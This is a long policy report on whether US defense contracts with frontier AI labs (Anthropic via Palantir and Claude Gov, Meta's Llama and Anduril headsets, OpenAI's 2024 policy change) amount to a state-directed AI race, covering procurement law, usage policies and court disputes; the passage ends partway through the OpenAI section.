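# US defense contracts with frontier AI labs, and whether they make the AI race state-directed

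## How the Pentagon buys AI, and what a state-directed race would look like

Since 2024, US military and intelligence agencies have become customers of the five "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). The labs supply some of their work directly to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). Some reaches soldiers and analysts through defense contractors, chiefly Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Anduril, which builds drones and other weapons.

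The labs were racing one another well before the first of these contracts, but the contracts raise the question of whether the government has begun to direct that race. Who directs it matters in a democracy because voters and legislators can hold officials to account for a public program but see little of the terms that officials and companies settle in private. The answer depends on how the Pentagon buys AI, since the form of a contract largely determines who pays, who may set limits and what happens when the two sides disagree.

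### Why the military buys from civilian companies

For much of the Cold War, the Pentagon funded so much advanced technology that it had little need to look elsewhere for it. In 1960, US defense research made up 36 percent of the world's spending on research and development, according to Gallo's *The Global Research and Development Landscape*. The Pentagon has since lost that dominance. The federal government as a whole funded less than a fifth of American research and development in 2023, according to War on the Rocks, a defense-policy publication, though the Pentagon still supplies about half of that federal funding and remains the dominant funder of engineering.

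AI is an extreme case of the shift. Industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Bowne, a military lawyer, argued in a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), that AI differs from earlier military technologies because civilian firms fund and advance it for business and consumer uses. The five technology companies that spent the most on research spent a combined $130 billion on it in 2020. Language models are also unusually general. The same model can draft a sales letter and summarize an intelligence report, so the military has little reason to commission one from scratch.

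Pentagon policy has also come to favor commercial products. When the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with four of the labs in July 2025, it described its method as a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO 2025). Kwastel and Murphy (2026), in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, written for MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, trace that preference through a series of orders issued in 2025, including an April executive order that put commercial products first. The orders aimed to have companies, rather than the department, bear as much as possible of the cost of developing and testing new technology. This saves public money, but a buyer that leaves development costs to companies also gives up one of the usual ways of controlling what they develop.

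### Two legal routes

Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook of thousands of pages. In a traditional FAR purchase, officials describe in detail what they want and hold an open competition. The winner accepts clauses that private customers rarely ask for, including government audits, special accounting standards and the government's right to end the contract whenever it likes. Losing bidders can protest. If the government and the company later disagree, the company must usually keep working and seek money afterwards under the Contract Disputes Act (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

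Part 12 of the FAR sets simpler rules for buying products already on the commercial market. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, described it in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) as the most common way for federal agencies to buy AI. The government takes roughly the same terms as other customers, including the seller's limits on use, so it is ordinary for a company to restrict what the government may do with its product. An agency that wants broader rights has to ask for them, and often has to pay.

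The other route is the "other transaction", so called because it is neither a standard contract nor a grant. Congress first gave the power to the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, in 1989 and has widened it several times since. The FAR does not apply. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, says officials and the company draft the agreement from a "blank sheet of paper". The prototype agreement, which pays for a trial system, is the form that matters most for the labs.

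"Prototype" is a generous word here. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, it includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A lab therefore need not invent anything; trying out a finished model on military logistics could qualify. The project must also meet one of four conditions:

- a "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part;
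- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

A company of any size counts as "nontraditional" if it has not recently done Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards. GAO classifies Microsoft as nontraditional in its list of the largest recipients. A frontier lab should have little trouble qualifying.

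Oversight of prototype projects increases with their expected cost. A project that officials expect to cost between $100 million and $500 million needs a written finding from the head of the contracting office. The Pentagon must notify Congress 30 days ahead only if the expected cost exceeds $500 million. The 2025 agreements, worth up to $200 million each, fall in the lower range. If the Pentagon chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds, it may award a production contract without a new competition. That contract can be much larger than the prototype agreement, though a large one requires notice to Congress.

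Other transactions appeal to AI companies. GAO has reported that concerns over intellectual property, slow awards and the need to build an accounting system for one customer put commercial firms off ordinary defense work. Bowne, who surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms, found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract law, but wanted quick awards and negotiable terms. An other transaction starts from a problem rather than a specification, lets engineers talk to the people who will use the system, and allows frequent changes. For companies that replace their models every few months, a fixed specification would soon describe an obsolete product. Bowne was arguing for wider use of other transactions, and Pentagon commitments through them did grow, from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO.

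This flexibility has drawbacks for both sides. Other transactions are exempt from many of the rules on competition and pricing, and Congress has never expressly created a process for protesting them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). GAO reviewed 18 weapon programs that had used prototype agreements and found that ten planned to return to standard contracts for production because officials wanted to see contractors' costs more clearly. The company loses the automatic protection of the Contract Disputes Act, so in a dispute it has only the rights it negotiated at the start.

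There is also some doubt about how much other transactions can cover. The law still requires them to involve research or a prototype, so Kwastel and Murphy want Congress to create a new kind for finished commercial products. A prototype agreement becomes a poorer fit as a lab's military business comes to resemble ordinary software sales.

Not every lab signs a contract with the government. When a contractor builds a lab's model into its own platform, the Pentagon's contract is with the contractor, and the lab's rights may depend on a private agreement between the lab and that contractor.

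### Ceilings, usage policies and secret networks

Press reports usually give a contract's ceiling, the most the government can pay under it. The obligation, the sum the government has legally committed, can be far smaller. The Army once gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, and later cut the program back. From fiscal 2021 to 2024, the Pentagon obligated $1.7 billion to Microsoft under all its other transaction (OT) agreements, according to GAO. A headline figure of "$200 million" for an AI lab is likewise a ceiling and doesn't show how much the lab has received.

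A usage policy is the contractual list of things a customer may not do with a model. A lab can also enforce its policy technically, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running classifiers, smaller programs that flag or block such requests. The "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon began to demand in 2026 would replace the lab's list with the limits of the law.

Secrecy partly determines whether a lab can see what its customer is doing. A security clearance is the government's permission for a person to handle classified information. The government grants it after a background investigation, normally only to US citizens, and an employer or agency must sponsor the application. Companies also need their own clearance to hold classified contracts. A lab with many foreign researchers can therefore put only part of its staff on such work, and the rest cannot inspect what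 military users ask of the model.

The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level", according to the harm that a leak would do. IL4 covers unclassified information that still needs protection, such as personnel records. IL5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including data from national security systems. IL6 covers information classified up to secret. The department's public scale has traditionally stopped there, but officials and vendors use IL7 for systems classified above secret, usually top secret. Moving a model from IL5 to IL6 can affect monitoring as well as security requirements, because a company that can watch for misuse on its own servers may be unable to do so inside a secret network. Tillipman argues that enforcement in practice depends less on a contract's wording than on the technical controls the vendor can maintain once the model is inside a government system.

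### Steering without owning

The US government does not own the frontier labs, but scholars of American industrial policy would not take that as proof that it has no influence over them. In *America Inc.?*, Weiss (2014) attributes the country's record of innovation to a "national security state", a complex of agencies, programs and part-public, part-private arrangements that grew up around permanent readiness for war and the pursuit of technological supremacy. It includes civilian bodies as well as the Pentagon. IBM developed its computer expertise while working on SAGE, an air-defense system, and In-Q-Tel, a CIA-funded venture fund, supported research that led to Google Earth. In what Weiss calls "spin-around", agencies encourage companies to develop a commercial product so that the government can later buy it off the shelf, more cheaply and reliably than a custom-made one.

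Block (2008), in *Swimming Against the Current*, found a similar pattern with less military involvement. The federal government had greatly expanded its capacity to help private firms bring new technologies to market during the decades when free-market ideas dominated US politics, and party politics kept this "hidden developmental state" out of public debate. Block, Keller and Negoita (2024), in *Revisiting the Hidden Developmental State*, judged that the system had since become more elaborate. Wade (2017), in *The American paradox*, goes further and describes a state that has actively disguised its industrial policy since the 1980s.

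This work implies that ownership is a poor test of state direction. A government can steer a willing, entirely private company through research money, early orders or the prospect of a large purchase. But if any public support counts as steering, nearly every large American technology company is under state direction, and the term no longer separates one case from another. The frontier labs also already had investors and paying customers when the Pentagon came to them, whereas in the classic cases, such as integrated circuits in the 1960s, the government arrived early, when private demand was thin. The history shows that steering by contract is possible in the United States, but showing that any particular AI contract does this requires its own evidence.

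### Commercial racing and state-directed racing

In a commercial race, labs race each other for customers, investment and talent, while in a state-directed race they race toward goals that a government sets, pays for or enforces. A lab can do both at once. Five questions help distinguish the two in a given contract.

| Question | Answer that fits commercial racing | Answer that counts as state direction |
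|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Investors and ordinary customers cover the cost of building models; the Pentagon pays to use them | Public money covers so much of the training or computing that the lab could not keep to its plans without it |
| Who sets the technical goals? | The lab builds for the general market and adapts a finished model | Officials specify abilities that the lab must build into its next models |
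| Who sets the conditions of use? | The lab's usual policy applies, or the two sides bargain freely | The government imposes its terms on the labs, whatever their own policies |
| Who can refuse? | A lab can decline or walk away and lose only the sale | The government punishes refusal or compels the work |
| Does the pace change? | The lab would train and release its models on the same schedule anyway | The lab moves faster because the government asks, pays or threatens |

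The answers about technical goals and pace bear most directly on the race, because they concern what a lab builds and how soon. Conditions of use mostly concern a model that already exists. A government that insists on wide rights over a product controls its own use of that product, but this falls short of controlling the lab. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out, however, that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its contract requirements can become de facto rules well outside the military. If labs began to redesign their models for everyone to satisfy the Pentagon, its conditions of use would have become technical goals.

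Under American law, companies can by default refuse to work for the government. According to Bowne, a Chinese company cannot keep its technology from a government that wants it, whereas the United States must attract private firms and can rarely compel them. The main exception he names is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president order companies to put federal orders first. But the government can also pressure companies without such an order, because it is both a regulator and a very large customer and can make refusal harmful to their business.

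A contract's effect on pace is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how fast the lab would have moved without the contract. A lab that hires engineers with security clearances and opens a Washington sales office has changed its business, but it may not have trained any model sooner. Better evidence would be a lab that moved up a training run or cut safety testing short to meet a military deadline.

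## Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon: a lab's model enters classified systems

Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to put a model on the US government's classified networks, which it did through a contractor. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on servers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Anthropic's first direct agreement with the CDAO came eight months later.

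### What each company supplied

Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which were already on general sale. Palantir supplied its AI Platform, which connects a language model to an organization's data and software, and a hosting environment. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, had accredited that environment to IL6, the level for secret information. AWS supplied the underlying servers and SageMaker, a service for running machine-learning models.

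Much of the work the companies proposed for Claude was clerical, such as sifting large volumes of data and preparing documents, but they also proposed using it to help officials make decisions under time pressure. Businesses already used the product. To show what it could do, Palantir's chief technology officer cited an insurance company that had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours. The companies did not announce a price.

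Amazon could already deliver Claude without Palantir. In June 2024, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, two of the Claude 3 models went on sale in AWS's marketplace for the intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, its service for government customers. But an agency that buys a model alone still has to connect it to its own records and get the resulting system approved. Many of these agencies already used Palantir's accredited software. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) said more generally that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage as Washington hurried to adopt AI.

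### Selling through a contractor

The Pentagon's contract was with the contractor, so Anthropic's usage policy applied to the Pentagon indirectly. The companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to the policy, and the Pentagon used Claude through those platforms. A lab that sells this way avoids years of work on accreditation and government sales, but has less contact with the customer. For example, when a senior Pentagon official later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, the complaint was about a remark the executive had made to a software vendor.

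Palantir also runs a program called FedStart, which sells other companies the ability to run their own products inside its accredited environment. In April 2025, Palantir announced that Anthropic would use FedStart to offer its Claude application for sensitive unclassified work, up to IL5. Under this arrangement, Anthropic sells its own product but relies on Palantir's security approvals.

Selling through a contractor makes it easier for a lab to enter the military market, but it probably weakens the lab's position there. A platform that can run one company's model can usually run a competitor's, so the contractor may be able to replace the lab more easily than the agency could replace the contractor. The public also gets less information, since an agency's contract with Palantir need not show what share of the money goes to Anthropic or on what terms.

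Anthropic meanwhile sought its own approvals. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed when it sued the Pentagon, dates this work to 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later set out the undisputed facts in that case. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month process. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for workloads at IL4 and IL5 and at FedRAMP High, the top level of the civilian government's cloud-security program.

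Palantir had therefore been offering Claude at the secret level for seven months before officials approved it for these unclassified systems. The CDAO award followed in July, and in August Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Claude still ran on partners' platforms.

### Exceptions for government customers

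Anthropic's ordinary usage policy would have ruled out much intelligence work, because it forbids uses including exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons and putting people under surveillance without their consent. In June 2024 the company announced contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons.

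Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a public help page, lists what the company considers before it relaxes its rules for an agency: whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, and how much "independent and democratic oversight" the agency is under. Suppliers don't usually assess the oversight of their customers. Doing so gives a private company a reason to withhold a product from a public body it considers insufficiently accountable, though Congress and the courts are supposed to provide that check.

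Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon became much looser than its published ones. The district court found that by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In December 2025, the public page still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception, and it listed malicious cyber operations and domestic surveillance among the uses that remained forbidden. The two texts may be consistent if a lawful military operation does not count as "malicious", but a reader of the public page would probably not have guessed that Anthropic had agreed to offensive cyber operations. The details became public because the company and the Pentagon went to court.

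Throughout, Anthropic's policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's version of the policy also had other limits, and when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove them all in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic refused to drop these two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The ban was much narrower than a refusal to help with weapons, since Amodei did not object to partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and called them vital to the defense of democracy.

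### Claude Gov

Changing a contract does not change how a model behaves. Anthropic trains its commercial models to refuse many requests that look dangerous, and a model that has learned to avoid secret documents is of little use to an intelligence analyst. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had the same difficulty in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

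Claude Gov is a set of Claude models that Anthropic trained further for national security users. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025, and Anthropic announced them that June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), they "refuse less" when handling classified material and are better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, interpreting cybersecurity data, and working in languages and dialects that matter to national security agencies. Anthropic said it built the models on direct feedback from government customers and put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

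The district court described three layers of protection in commercial Claude: training that steers the model toward human values and intentions, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov's real-time safeguards are much more limited. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or otherwise affect the model.

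### What Anthropic can see and control

Once a Claude model is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The court therefore called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. If an agency used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic might learn of it only from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press.

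Anthropic has more influence over a model before delivery. A deployed model is static, and replacing it means training a new one. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), written for a parallel case in the federal appeals court in Washington, acknowledges that the company can influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". Training can make a model less likely to do certain things, even when the contract permits them. This influence is also limited, because the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

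Judges have disagreed about how much this remaining influence matters. The California court noted in August 2026 that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The appeals court took the Pentagon's fears more seriously. In an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), it observed that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards. Its majority ruled in September that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

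The technical facts are consistent with both views. Anthropic cannot interfere with a model during an operation. But a customer that depends on a lab for its next model has to trust how the lab trains it, because tests cover only some of a model's behavior. Any lab that supplies the Pentagon with a closed model has the same influence through training.

### Reasons and objections

In February 2026, Amodei gave a political reason for serving these customers, writing of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies against autocratic adversaries. Anthropic was then defending itself against charges of disloyalty and had strong reason to stress its patriotism. But it had made a milder version of the argument in June 2024, when it wrote that AI, used responsibly, could help elected governments serve their citizens and promote peace and security. It also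 had a commercial motive, since the government is a large customer.

*Anthropic launches Claude Gov for U.S. national security agencies* (2025), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, classed the launch as a "hazard". No harm had occurred, but misuse or a security breach was considered plausible because the model handled classified information. That reasoning would apply to almost any model in intelligence work, but the worry about misuse has more substance here because Anthropic cannot see what its customer does.

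Some officials thought Anthropic's restrictions were too tight. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing a September 2025 report by the news site Semafor, described how the company's limits on surveillance stifled law enforcement agencies and annoyed the Trump administration. The Pentagon seems to have accepted the restrictions for longer. Anthropic says the department did not object to them when it began using Claude Gov, and the vetting agency granted the Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

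### The five questions

Judging by who paid for what, this looks like a commercial sale. Agencies bought the use of Claude, and there is no public sign that they financed its development. Anthropic invested its own resources in entering the market. The July 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, while Amodei says Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Since Anthropic could forgo that much, it did not depend on the Pentagon's money to keep going.

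It is less clear whether the government sets Anthropic's technical goals. The agencies' feedback shaped Claude Gov, which Anthropic would presumably not have built without them. But Claude Gov is a specialized version of an existing model, and there is no public evidence that officials specified what Anthropic's next general models must do.

Anthropic wrote the conditions of use, then relaxed them in bargaining with the Pentagon, and the government got most of what it wanted. Each side could refuse. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions for more than a year without penalty, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. That freedom lasted until the dispute of early 2026, when the government punished Anthropic for keeping the same two prohibitions.

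The partnership cannot have sped up the development of Claude 3 and 3.5, which were already finished when Palantir began to offer them. There is no public evidence that Anthropic started a later training run sooner or shortened its testing for the agencies. The sales may have given Anthropic another reason to improve Claude at cyber operations and long software projects, but its business customers were already paying for better programming.

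## Meta: open models and headsets for soldiers

Meta gave its Llama models away, while Anthropic doesn't publish the files that make up Claude, so an agency can get Claude only through a deal Anthropic has accepted. On November 4, 2024, three days before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership, Meta said that US defense and intelligence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work.

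### An exception to the ban

Until then, Meta's acceptable use policy had banned using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries", as Deccan Herald reported, and for espionage. Meta kept the ban but exempted the US government and its contractors. It also gave access to agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Mobile World Live.

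In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named 14 partners that would bring Llama to government, including cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, consultancies such as Deloitte, and defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, was adapting Llama for planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

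Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, justified the decision mainly by competition with China. He expected one open model to become a world standard, as Linux and Android had, and to be used in infrastructure, manufacturing and finance. Because China was investing heavily in its own open models, he thought democracies would benefit if the standard were American. This is a better argument for giving Llama away than for letting soldiers use it, since a world standard depends on millions of civilian developers. For military use specifically, Clegg argued that language models could help with logistics, cyber defense and tracking terrorist financing.

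Meta also had a more awkward reason to talk about China, because Reuters had reported days earlier that Chinese researchers with military ties had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that its policy did not allow such use (Fortune, 2024). The report strengthened the case against open release, but once Meta had opened Llama to the Pentagon, it could answer that US forces benefited too. The report probably did not cause that decision, because Scale had begun adapting Llama for the military well before Reuters published it.

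### What a contractor can do with open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Meta calls Llama "open source", but "open weights" is more exact because it publishes the weights without the training data. A contractor can copy the weights onto its own computers, disconnect those computers from the internet and train the model further on its own documents. Lockheed Martin (2024) put Llama into a text-analysis tool that runs on its own premises.

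Scale went further with Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it fine-tuned, meaning it trained the finished model on a smaller, specialized set of examples. These included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, according to SourceForge's product listing, *Defense Llama*. Maginative's *Scale AI and Meta Introduce Defense Llama* reported that the model was also meant to write in the style that the Director of National Intelligence prescribes for intelligence reports, and that Scale tested its knowledge of military terms on benchmarks made for the Pentagon. Scale offered the model only inside Donovan, its platform for government users, in "controlled U.S. government environments", according to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024).

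DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) appeared on the day of Meta's announcement. It reported that Scale had spent much of the previous year adapting the model and that officials were already trying it on classified networks. Meta had presumably consented while its published policy still banned military use, which suggests that a company's public policy may reveal little about its private dealings.

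Claude Gov and Defense Llama do similar jobs, but Anthropic trained Claude Gov itself and so keeps its influence over each new version, while Scale adapted Meta's Llama to make Defense Llama. A contractor with open weights can train away whatever refusals Meta built in, and doesn't need Meta for updates. Meta's only remaining control over a released model is its license, and ChatBIT showed that a license does little against users beyond the reach of American courts. Meta cannot recall copies of a model it has already released, though it can decline to publish the next one.

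For the Pentagon, this removes the danger of a supplier cutting off access during a dispute. But someone else then has to adapt, test and support the models, and the Pentagon pays contractors to do that. Scale won a $99 million Army deal in 2025 and then a Pentagon agreement with a $100 million ceiling, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon raised that ceiling to $500 million because it was "pushing the limits" of the original, a Scale executive said in Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The contract covers sifting data and helping officials make decisions, but how much of that work uses Llama is not public.

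Llama is free, so Meta earns little directly from any of this. But it has an interest in Scale's success, because it was already an investor in 2024 and bought a much larger stake in June 2025. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

### Headsets

Meta also wanted its own government customers. It advertised for a *Director of Public Sector Enablement* to sell AI and augmented reality to public agencies and work with engineers on "adapting our offerings for government" needs. Storyboard18, citing Forbes, reported that by May 2025 Meta was recruiting former Pentagon and national security officials, preferably with active security clearances.

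On May 29, 2025, Meta and Anduril announced that they would build headsets and related equipment, including an AI-powered helmet, to let soldiers see more of the battlefield and control drones and other autonomous machines. Meta contributed augmented-reality and AI technology, much of which it had developed for consumers over the previous decade. Anduril contributed Lattice, its software for combining data from many sensors and machines. Part of Lattice links devices over encrypted connections and sends the most important traffic first when bandwidth is short (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The deal reunited Meta with Palmer Luckey, who co-founded Anduril after selling his headset company, Oculus, to Meta in 2014.

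The companies said they had used private capital and no taxpayer money, and that commercial parts would save the military billions of dollars, according to ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025). But they were building for a particular buyer, the Army, which was replacing its troubled Microsoft headset program. Anduril had taken over from Microsoft as lead supplier earlier that year. Meta and Anduril had reportedly bid together for a $100 million contract in the successor program, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), which SiliconANGLE said could be worth up to $22 billion.

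Months later, in September 2025, the Army awarded contracts for prototype hardware to Anduril, with Meta as its partner, and to Rivet, a startup working closely with Palantir, according to Janes. The two are still competing. By October 2026 Rivet had delivered 70 prototypes of its smart glasses, while Anduril had developed a bulkier headset that resembled Microsoft's (Terrill 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Rivet's chief executive hopes soldiers will give orders to an AI agent that directs robots and drones. If the Army comes to want that too, a headset contract could bring a language model into combat.

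### Executives in uniform

Two weeks after the Anduril announcement, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, became a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. He joined Detachment 201, a unit the Army had created for senior technology executives to advise it part-time while keeping their jobs. The other founding members were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

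Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). The interviewees strongly supported bringing technical talent into the Army, but nearly all objected to how the Army had done it. The executives' companies were selling to the military, and the Army had set no clear rule requiring the new officers to stay out of such business. Several officials feared that any later contract for those companies would look like favoritism. The Next Web reported that Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, later asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments broke conflict-of-interest law.

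An Army spokesman answered in The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* that there was "plenty of precedent" for such programs. Sankar wrote in The Free Press that none of the four needed to pad his résumé and all felt called to serve. Katherine Kuzminski, a military personnel expert at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the country would need more such people in a Pacific war, including logistics experts from companies like FedEx.

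A year later the Army described stricter rules. A spokesman said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that members had to disclose their finances confidentially and withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests, that lawyers reviewed each task, and that the law barred members from choosing vendors. These rules govern what an officer does in uniform, so Bosworth's company can still sell to the Army, and he still has the advantage of knowing its senior leaders and their problems.

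The Army says the first four advised on munitions supply chains, counter-drone technology and autonomous systems, including how to apply methods from self-driving cars to aerial and maritime robots. There is no public evidence that Bosworth influenced the headset award. The three executives who joined in June 2026 came from the internet-services company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and, formerly, Reddit. None of them was working for a frontier lab.

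Detachment 201 is weak evidence of state direction, because its executives advise the Army. If anything, this gives their companies a chance to shape what the government asks for.

### Muse and the Pentagon

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, but did not release its weights as it had with Llama (Quartz, 2026). Contractors can keep using their copies of Llama, but those copies will fall further behind the best models. To use Muse on a classified network, the Pentagon would need an agreement with Meta or a company Meta had authorized, and they would have to settle the same questions about access and permitted uses that Anthropic faced.

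There is no public sign that Meta has sold Muse to a defense customer. It has aimed the models at consumers and businesses. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented the July version as a step toward "personal superintelligence". In September, Meta launched a personal agent and a business unit to help companies use AI. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) described the October release as built for personal and professional agents.

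Meta was also missing when the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the eight companies, which include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, by then the owner of xAI. Neither side has publicly explained Meta's absence. Part of the reason may be that Muse Spark was only weeks old and Meta had little experience selling models to large organizations. The Pentagon could also already get Llama through Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which were on the list. But open weights alone would not have made an agreement pointless, because the Pentagon also reached one with Reflection, a startup that set out to build open models.

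Meta was also slower than its competitors to let federal officials evaluate its models. In June 2026 it was the only major US developer that had not agreed to this, and the administration was pressing it to do so, according to Reuters, citing the New York Times. The reviews were voluntary, and Meta said it hoped to sign soon. An executive order that month gave officials up to 30 days to assess a model before its release to trusted partners, so such reviews would, if anything, slow a lab down.

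### How much the government directs

Meta pays for its own models. It raised its 2026 capital spending forecast to $130 billion, according to CIO Dive. Scale's entire $500 million contract is less than half a percent of that, and the money goes to Scale. However, the Army has been helping to pay for headset prototypes since September 2025.

The Army also sets goals for the headsets, because the companies are competing to meet a military program's needs. This resembles Weiss's "spin-around", except that Meta developed the underlying technology for consumers without government encouragement. The military's goals affected Llama only when contractors adapted the finished model, and there is no evidence that officials told Meta what to build into Llama or Muse.

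Meta set the conditions for using Llama and chose to relax them, though it can do little to enforce them. It could have refused the exception or the Anduril partnership, and no penalty for staying out of the May agreements is publicly known. But Meta has largely lost the ability to refuse military use of Llama, because the Pentagon's contractors would still have the weights if it withdrew permission.

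The Army's program may well have sped up Meta's work on headsets, but defense demand doesn't seem to have done the same for its models. Llama 3 was already public when Meta announced the exception, and Meta has released its Muse models in quick succession without any known defense customer for them. Clegg described Meta's work as part of a national race against China, but he was defending a strategy of open release that Meta had chosen for itself and has since abandoned for its leading models.

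## OpenAI and Anduril: from a ban on military use to drone defense

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, ten months before Meta relaxed its own. By December, OpenAI was working with Anduril on defenses against drones. A mistake by the software in these systems could lead a soldier to shoot at the wrong aircraft.

### The January 2024 rewording

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The weapons ban stayed, but the general ban on military use disappeared. An army payroll office, for example, could now use ChatGPT, which a plain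 reading of the old text would have ruled out.

OpenAI did not announce the change, which was part of a longer rewrite intended to make the policy "clearer" and "more readable". It explained the change more fully after reporters noticed it. The company was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and Verdict quoted a spokesperson as saying it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the old rule at Davos as "essentially a blanket prohibition", NBC San Diego reported. She also said OpenAI was discussing tools to reduce veteran suicide, according to Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects*.

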